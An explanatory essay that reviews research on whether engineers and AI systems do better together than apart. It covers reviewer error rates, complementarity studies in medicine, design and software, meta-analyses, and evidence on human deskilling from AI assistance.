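OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. At that rate, a reviewer who fixes four in ten wrong answers could spoil almost half of the right ones and still improve the results. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer can spoil only three right answers in a list of 1,000 and still improve the results. Most firms would be happy with an engineer who wrongly changes one right answer in a hundred, but that engineer would make the results worse, spoiling about ten answers and fixing four.

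The real limit may be even tighter, because *c* probably falls as AI improves. If an AI stops making obvious mistakes, the ones that remain are harder to spot. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a reviewer catches only 10% of its errors, the reviewer can spoil at most about 0.1% of its right answers before the two together become less accurate than the AI alone.

But the formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong for a bridge. An engineer who doubts a sound member will usually make it thicker and waste some steel, while a missed error could bring the bridge down. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a spoiled answer, the limit is 100 times as high, so the reviewer of the 99% AI can spoil about 40% of its right answers and still do more good than harm. This holds only if the engineer errs on the safe side, because trimming a sound member to save steel may add the kind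 of error that the review is supposed to catch.

A team also has to beat the person alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved when a team beats both the engineer and the AI on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a weld will crack. If the engineer never departs from an answer that both of them gave, the team beats both if and only if the engineer is right more than half the time when overruling the AI, and the AI is right more than half the time when the engineer gives in.

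### Two groups of doctors

Campagner and colleagues applied their result to seven medical studies, because it needs data that is hard to find in engineering. In each study, doctors gave their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's, then made a final decision. The counts in the paper are detailed enough to calculate *o* and *c*. The table gives both values for a study of knee scans with a simulated AI and a study of bowel videos with a real one.

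| | Knee scans | Bowel videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors right alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI right alone | 80% | 73% |
| AI's wrong answers that doctors fixed (*c*) | 66% | 42% |
| AI's right answers that doctors spoiled (*o*) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Right together | 77% | 80% |

The knee radiologists caught far more of the AI's mistakes, but they did worse with the AI than it did alone because they also rejected a fifth of its right answers, mostly by sticking to their own wrong diagnosis. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched in only 46 of 284 cases. A hospital that counted only the mistakes they caught would think them the better reviewers.

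Doctors working with the AI outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting a strong AI. That does not fit the knee study well, because the radiologists there seem to have trusted the AI too little. They kept their own diagnosis in 202 of the 223 cases where they had initially been right and the AI was wrong.

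### Design teams before language models

Engineering researchers were testing human-AI teams before language models could design anything useful. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, gave design teams a deep-learning AI and abruptly changed the problem partway through the work. The AI improved the performance of weak teams before the change, but it hurt strong teams throughout.

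Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of the university's research, reports that when teams designed truss bridges, those with AI started ahead of those without it but later did no better or fell behind. It attributes the strong teams' trouble to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence, which produced an "illusion of success".

The review formula gives a simpler reason to expect this if the roles are reversed, so that the team does the work and the AI suggests changes. A strong team has less to gain than a weak one because it makes few mistakes for the AI to fix and many good decisions that the AI could spoil. The abrupt change may also have hurt the performance of an AI that had learned from one kind of problem, whereas a current language model could at least read the new specification.

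Two later studies used HyForm, an online platform on which teams design drones and plan their delivery routes. In the earlier one, *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI advisers coordinated, performed and adapted to disruption better than teams without them. They also spent more effort on handling information and explored a wider range of designs. The data probably come from an experiment described in *Data on the design and operation of drones* (Zhang, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021). It had 264 participants in 44 teams of six. Half the teams had AI advisers, and the researchers changed the team structure without warning halfway through.

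In the later study, by contrast, the AI systems were members of the team. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Through Communication*, had these "AI Partners" work alongside people in real time, responding to requests and acting on their own initiative. When the researchers changed the design constraints without warning, the mixed teams performed about as well as all-human teams but struggled more with coordination and communication.

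These two studies are the closest engineering research comes to comparing the two aims. In the advice study, people kept all the jobs and AI helped them, as in the augmentation framing. In the partner study, AI filled places that people would otherwise have held, as in the replacement framing. Teams with AI advice outperformed all-human teams, while teams with AI teammates only matched them.

But these studies don't show that advice works better. They ran at different times with different AI systems, and one changed the team while the other changed the design problem. Each study compared its AI teams with its own human teams, and nobody randomly assigned teams to AI advisers or AI partners. Matching the human teams can also be a good result for a firm. If three people and two AI systems do as well as five people, for example, output per person is two thirds higher.

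Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2022), in *When Faced with Increasing Complexity*, studied people who designed drones individually on HyForm. AI assistance helped most with moderately complex objectives and less with highly complex ones. The people with AI explored more alternatives, while those without it spent more effort adjusting the details of a design.

These experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so they can show that AI helps engineers. An experiment would also have to test the AI alone to show that engineers help AI. Results from the AI systems of that time are also weak evidence about agents that can now redesign a stent without help.

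### Engineers with language models

In *LLM-based Visual Code Completion for Aerospace Geometric Design*, Yong, Marsh and colleagues (2026) built and tested an assistant based on GPT-5.4 for software in which engineers create aircraft wings by connecting blocks on a screen. The assistant suggested the next blocks and explained its reasoning, and engineers could preview, accept or discard the suggestions. Two experienced Airbus engineers each attempted 18 tasks, half with the assistant and half without.

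| Difficulty | Without assistant | With assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 34 seconds, 6 of 6 completed | 78 seconds, 6 of 6 completed |
| Medium | 62 seconds, 4 of 6 completed | 172 seconds, 4 of 6 completed |
| Hard | 259 seconds, 2 of 6 completed | 173 seconds, 5 of 6 completed |

The assistant took 113 seconds on average to work out a solution, long enough for an engineer to finish an easy task three times. The wait was worthwhile on hard tasks, where the engineers often got stuck and gave up. The engineers found its suggestions useful but hard to understand.

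With two engineers and six attempts in each cell of the table, one different result would change a completion rate by 17 percentage points. At each level of difficulty, the engineers always did the tasks without the assistant first, so practice may explain some of the improvement on hard tasks. Practice cannot explain the slower times on easy tasks, because it should have made the assisted attempts faster. The delay may shrink as models get faster.

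*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) tested how well people choose among designs that an AI has already produced. In the study, 156 students had to pick the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16 designs. Of the students, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and the other 127 were taking an engineering design course. In one problem, a fire department needed a drone that could carry at least 10 kilograms of equipment, hover for a long time and stay steady in crosswinds.

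Some students saw pictures of the drones, some saw performance figures and some saw both. Those who saw only the figures chose most accurately. The students liked drones that looked conventional and symmetrical. They chose less accurately when they had more options.

The test gave human judgment little chance to help, so the result is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The right answer was the drone that performed best in a simulator, and the performance figures contained most of what a student needed to find it. A program could rank the designs on those figures without human help. In a real project, an experienced engineer might see from the picture that the battery is impossible to reach, a problem that would not appear in the simulator's results. Most of the participants were also second-year students, who had little experience to draw on.

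In a field experiment with people who develop consumer products at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI matched teams without AI on innovation tasks, according to *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026). AI augmented these individuals by making up for missing colleagues, but a manager could take the result as a reason to put fewer people on each project. As with the drone teams, this result does not show that a person with AI did better than AI would have done alone.

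### Software developers

The best-known experiment on software developers found that AI slowed them down. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on major open-source projects. They supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

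*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR started in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

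METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users stayed out of the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

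Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI can finish in two hours. With AI, the whole list takes about 19 hours instead of 38, a saving of about 50%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%.

A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, partly supports this idea. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The gain might be larger on tasks the developers never submitted, but nobody can measure that from this data.

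Self-reported gains are much higher. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR is sceptical that the gain is that large, with good reason, because developers in its first trial were wrongly sure that AI was helping them.

Another way around the selection problem is to give everyone the same task and an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone worked with AI, the comparison doesn't show how much the people contributed.

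*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni et al., 2026) is the clearest case of software developers and AI together outperforming either alone. It tested 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with an hour for each task. They passed 18.89% of the tasks alone (17 of 90) and 31.11% with Copilot (28 of 90). Copilot alone, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed 0.67% (3 of 450).

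But Luo and colleagues chose the tasks so that AI would fail them. They accepted a type of task only if their baseline model solved at most one of 20 examples and each of several other leading models solved at most one of ten. They used vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation to make the tasks hard for AI. This puts *p* close to zero in the review formula, so there are almost no right answers for a person to change to wrong ones, and nearly any contribution helps. The result shows that complementarity is possible in programming, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work.

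Luo and colleagues also note that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model. They tested models from mid-2025, and some of the tasks those models failed are probably easy for current agents. If AI alone passed 60% of the same tasks, it would outperform people working with Copilot, who passed 31%.

The finding about how the successful participants worked may be more lasting. About half of all participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, and 12 of the 15 best performers did so. Besides delegating the typing, they let the AI change their minds about the method, as Autor and Manyika hoped a collaborator would.

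### What happens on average

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Most of the experiments tested older AI systems, and few involved engineering.

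The results varied by task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the findings as losses for teams when they had to decide something, such as choosing between given options, and gains when they had to create something. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that teams were catching up as AI improved.

A newer and larger analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests otherwise. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 70% of people working alone. But teams again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), by a wider margin than in the 2024 analysis.

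The second comparison rests on much less data. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came from the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone. The deficit shrinks to −0.20 without the eight of these experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues flagged as outliers.

Some of the deficit also comes from comparing the team with whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. Even if they are equally good at a task, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment. With 25 scores in each group, that one will look about 0.11 standard deviations better than it really is, on average. This bias disappears when one side is clearly better, and it is too small to explain a deficit of 0.35 unless the groups are very small.

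The analysis was itself automated. OpenAI models searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers. A Claude model then checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at screening and 83% at full-text review, and found no incorrect figures in the extracted data. The researchers also checked samples of 30 papers themselves, but they describe this as a sanity check and warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

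An engineer's job includes both deciding and creating. Accepting or rejecting a stress report is a decision, while proposing concepts for a bracket is creation. If the 2024 pattern holds in engineering, a firm should expect more from an engineer and an AI developing concepts together than from an engineer who approves or rejects the AI's calculations. However, many firms will ask engineers to approve or reject work once agents produce most of it.

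In the 2026 analysis, AI alone did much better than people alone on decision tasks and about as well on creative tasks. Teams may therefore have done worse than AI alone on decisions because the AI was stronger at them, not because people are bad at deciding with AI.

### What decides whether a team gains

The best guide to whether a team will outperform both the person and the AI is how well the person does alone compared with the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the 2024 analysis that teams beat both when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The seven medical studies fit this pattern. A team's advantage on a given task may therefore be temporary, because the AI keeps improving and the engineer may not.

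The team also needs the person and the AI to make different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and an engineer 85%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 1.5% of the time, so a team that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right 98.5% of the time. If the engineer is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, the same team would be right only 90% of the time. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves more generally that no way of combining the two answers outperforms both the person and the AI alone once their errors are too strongly correlated.

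Engineers and AI are likely to make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points to shared literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. A structural engineer and a language model have both learned from the same textbooks and design codes, so they may overlook the same unusual load. An engineer who has visited the site knows something that the model does not. The engineer gains most from this kind of knowledge, just as the radiologists did better with background information that the AI lacked.

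Even when the engineer and the AI make different errors, the engineer has to work out which of them is right. Researchers disagree about whether explanations help. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more when the AI explained its answers, but Campagner and colleagues cite studies in which persuasive explanations made people more likely to defer to the AI. Both findings could be true if the AI is usually right, because a persuasive explanation would then raise the average score by leading people to accept more right answers, while also leading them to accept more wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues would prefer the AI to indicate how reliable each answer is or to offer alternative hypotheses. For example, it might list two ways a weld could crack instead of arguing for one.

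People also need time to do this. Sankaran and Banerjee observed 12 Microsoft researchers, in three teams, who had 100 minutes to produce a research paper with AI tools. All three teams complained that they could not keep up with what the AI produced, and one banned AI from the design of its experiment. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but had no record of whether the team accepted the result in 27 of them. Team members may still have read some of those results carefully in private. The session was short and had no comparison group, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

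More conversation between people does not always help. Sankaran and Banerjee also describe an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, in which pairs talked a task through aloud and then had an AI draft a document from the transcript. The pairs' documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale. The result is hard to interpret because the timing of sessions differed, some people dropped out, and the scoring method was sensitive to length.

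Dividing the work is more promising. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better, both against people alone and against the better of the two, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the analysis did not correct for the number of factors it tested, but dividing the work might help because each side can do the part it is better at. Suppose a bracket is right only if both its loads and its calculations are right. The engineer gets each of these right 90% of the time, while the AI gets the loads right 70% of the time and the calculations 95%. If errors in the two parts are independent, the engineer alone gets 81% of brackets right and the AI alone gets 66.5%, but they get 85.5% right if the engineer does the loads and the AI does the calculations.

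| Who does the work | Loads right | Calculations right | Bracket right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer alone | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| AI alone | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Engineer sets loads, AI calculates | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

An engineer and an AI together outperform either alone when each part of a task goes to whichever does it better. No one reviews the work, so no one can change a right answer to a wrong one. Dividing the work this way requires someone to know which of the two is better at each part.

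Recent tests suggest that AI still has weaknesses an engineer could make up for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article attributes this weakness to training by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer.

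Setting the loads on an unfamiliar bracket takes more judgment than calculation, so a team that divides the work this way may keep its advantage for some time. But if the AI in the example got the loads right 92% of the time, it would get 87.4% of the brackets right working alone, and the firm would do better to leave both parts to the AI.

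## Whether engineers lose their skills

If the engineer sets the loads on every bracket and the AI does every calculation, the engineer stops practising calculation. This becomes a problem for the firm only when the AI makes a mistake, because the engineer it relies on to notice may not have sized a bracket by hand for years.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a paper about people who run automated industrial processes, long before engineers had AI agents. A designer who automates a process because people are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's phrase for these leftover tasks, "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

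Operators watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) noted that taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and thinking skill to diagnose the fault. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who only watches will come to perform more like a beginner. Yet operators are needed most when something has already gone wrong, as on Air France Flight 447.

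According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Engineers mostly need thinking skills like these.

Doing calculations by hand can help an engineer spot errors in a stress report. Suppose a 200-kilogram pump hangs 0.3 metres from a wall on a steel plate 60 millimetres deep and 10 millimetres thick. The pump weighs about 2,000 newtons, so the bending moment is 600 newton-metres and the stress in the plate is about 100 megapascals. If somebody enters the mass, 200, in a field for newtons, the software will calculate 10 megapascals. An engineer who has often done this calculation by hand will probably notice that the figure is ten times too low, but one who has always left it to software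 may not.

When engineers work with AI, experts may lose skills they had, novices may never acquire them, and both may misjudge what they can still do without AI.

### Novices who never learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on software developers. It recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

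The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the developers without AI would outscore the average developer with AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI did not.

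The groups differed most on debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also one of the skills people need to review code written by AI.

These developers were new to Trio, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. They were therefore more like engineers learning a new tool at work than students learning to program. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure whether the gap would last a month. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged people from stopping to learn.

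How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and grouped 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
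| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who handed it all the work, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, warns that these groups are too small to be reliable evidence on their own. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious developers who would have scored higher anyway.

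Other evidence on programmers is less alarming. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that combined several coding studies and found no significant effect of AI on learning. The analysis also found that people were more productive while they had AI, but that the gains did not carry over to tests without it.

Shen and Tamkin describe a similar result for consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The researchers who studied them called the AI an "exoskeleton". The consultants had failed to learn a skill from doing the work with AI, rather than losing one they already had.

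### When the AI goes away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. The participants were not engineers, and the tasks were fractions and reading comprehension. Some participants could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, while they worked. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

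| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Participants had to solve at least three of the 12 practice problems to be included, but people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

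In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test before the practice problems. As with the programmers, though, people chose how to use the AI.

People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so this is not deskilling in the usual sense. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems and seen the solutions to any they got wrong. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers lead people to expect tasks to take less time, so working without AI feels like more effort than before.

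The researchers do not know whether the effect would grow over months of use or disappear by the next morning. The participants were also paid the same whatever they answered, while an engineer who has to approve a bridge has a much stronger reason to keep trying.

### Experts who get worse

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from an observational study of doctors. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

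*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Anything else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the fall. The later group included more men, for example, but men have more adenomas, so that change should have raised detection. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. Other measures did not clearly get worse. The doctors found advanced adenomas at about the same rate, and cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards.

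*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A later trial in Norway, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three periods. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's detection rate after it stopped using AI differed significantly from its rate before it had AI.

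Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss either, because the confidence interval includes a drop from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

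No published study appears to have tested practising engineers' unaided skill before and after months of working with AI. The long studies of software engineers measure other things. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) tracked how professional engineers perceived their work and productivity over time. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote much more code and deleted much more. Such logs don't measure how well developers could work without their tools.

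Few AI researchers seem to be studying deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on the subject, although a keyword search can miss papers that use other words. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing studies do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using AI.

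A firm could test its own engineers for skill loss. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose measuring people's unaided performance periodically and dividing the change by the time between tests. They have tried their framework only in a computer simulation.

Suppose a firm hides 20 errors in a set of bracket calculations, and an engineer finds 16 in January. In July the engineer finds 13 of 20 in a new set, a fall of 15 percentage points. But with only 20 errors per test, chance alone would often produce a difference that large, so the firm would need to pool the results of many engineers. It would also need to make both sets equally hard.

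### People who don't notice

An engineer who doesn't know that a skill is fading will keep approving designs instead of practising or asking for a second opinion. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Joyner and colleagues that people may not notice the decline in their own skills. Maier and colleagues describe high-school students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT and then did worse in an exam without it, but did not recognise the decline. The developers in METR's first trial similarly misjudged how fast they worked with AI.

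People do sometimes notice that they are learning less with AI. Shen and Tamkin's AI users rated their own learning lower than the developers without AI did, and they had in fact learned less. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times, found that participants increasingly used AI for regular work but reported low confidence in solving complex problems without it. The study describes this as erosion of skills, but a person can lose confidence without losing skill, or the reverse.

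Confidence may also affect how carefully people check AI output. *Vibe Coding* describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research. People with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. The survey cannot show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first. But an engineer who overrates the AI and underrates their own ability to find its mistakes has little reason to look for them.

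### Skills that nobody misses

Losing a skill often does no harm. Few engineers can still produce a good drawing with pen and ruler, and hardly anyone wishes they could. CAD software draws lines more accurately, and if a computer breaks, the firm buys another. Engineers who gave up the slide rule did not become worse at designing bridges. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* compares the worries about AI with research on earlier technologies, which mostly suggests the opposite. It adds that people are often more capable when working with AI, even if they are not more capable alone.

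Handing work to a tool can also free people to learn something else. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI newly enabled them to do. About 37% described taking on work they could not do before, and another 12% described new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents. Some also learned new skills while working with AI. These are self-reports from developers at a company that sells AI coding tools. Also, a developer who can now produce a mobile app may not be able to fix one.

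Losing a skill matters if people still need it to check the machine's work or take over from it. Hand drafting can disappear safely because nobody needs to take over from CAD software with a pen. But an engineer who has to notice when the software is using the wrong load still needs to be able to estimate the stress in a bracket.

The harm also depends on how accurate the AI is. In the earlier example of 1,000 truss members, the engineer fixed 40 of the AI's 100 wrong sizes, which left 60 errors. If the engineer's skill declines and they fix only 30%, 70 errors remain, ten more than before. If the AI gets 990 sizes right, the same decline adds only one error. But a firm with a better AI will probably use it for more work, and if it sizes ten times as many members, the decline again adds ten errors. The remaining errors may also be more serious than the ones the AI has stopped making.

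### How each view reads the evidence

An advocate of replacement can take the colonoscopy study as a reason to leave the AI switched on. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If the AI adds eight percentage points whenever it is running, the advocate can argue that this gain outweighs a six-point drop in doctors' unaided detection rate on the rare days it fails. On this view, firms should spend the money on better automatic checks rather than rely on reviewers whose skills are fading.

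That argument assumes that the AI's benefit is real. Budzyń and colleagues say some doctors in those trials may have found fewer adenomas without AI because they had got used to having it, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining how each trial worked. Some trials in ordinary practice, including one at Zhou's hospital, found no benefit from the AI.

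Supporters of assistance can cite Shen and Tamkin's table. Everyone in it had the same AI and tasks, yet average scores ranged from 24% to 86%, which suggests that engineers can use AI without giving up learning. But the experiment also shows that building AI to assist engineers does not by itself protect their skills. Many of the developers learned little, even though the AI was an assistant and they decided what to ask it and which code to submit.

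People who reject the choice between replacement and assistance expect some skills to disappear and others to grow. Raisch and Krakowski's advice to move deliberately between automation and augmentation works only if a firm knows which skills it will need. For example, a firm that lets its engineers forget how welded brackets fail may need that knowledge when its printed brackets crack.

They could all accept the same measurements and still disagree, because they make different guesses about how many more years people will need to check AI's work. If that period is short, protecting engineers' skills is like teaching hand drafting in 1990, when CAD was replacing it. If it lasts decades, a firm that neglects those skills is giving up its last check on the design.

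### Designs that keep people practising

Maier and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant could help people without making them dependent on it. In their experiment, 704 people practised nine fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. The assistant gave guidance on how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if asked.

With this arrangement, people who had AI got 62% of the test questions right and people without it got 65%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out real harm. Fewer than 40% of the people with the basic assistant ever asked for a complete answer. Maier and colleagues think the small effort of asking may have discouraged them.

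Some participants also saw feedback between problems on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their own practice. Their odds of asking for a full answer on a given problem fell by about half (odds ratio 0.47), and their odds of getting a test question right rose by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The test result is borderline, and these participants did only about as well as those who never had AI. This kind of feedback is easy to provide, however, and doesn't reduce the help available.

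Rewarding people for asking for less help was less effective. Some participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they used no help or only general guidance, five if they asked for an intermediate result, and one if they asked for the whole answer. They asked for help less often but did no better on the test. The reward may have discouraged them from asking for useful hints as well as complete answers.

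Other designs limit how much the AI helps. In the high-school experiment that Maier and colleagues describe, an AI tutor that gave hints instead of solutions prevented the loss that unrestricted ChatGPT caused. But withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and people can get around the limits by opening another AI system.

People can also attempt a task before they see the AI's work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI. The students had no immediate advantage, but they gained the most on a later task without AI. In another study the paper cites, workers who started without unlimited AI access remembered the material better and produced better work, provided they had enough time.

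In an experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, 297 knowledge workers each wrote two short professional documents with AI. For the first document, some of them had to set goals and divide up the task before the AI would write a draft. This group wrote better first documents than the others, and their second documents were also better, even though the extra steps were gone. They also remembered the topics better three days later. However, everyone had AI for the second document, so the experiment does not measure what people could write alone.

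The workers found the extra steps more tiring and rated the AI as less helpful, even though they did better with it. A software company that judges its product by customer ratings would probably remove those steps.

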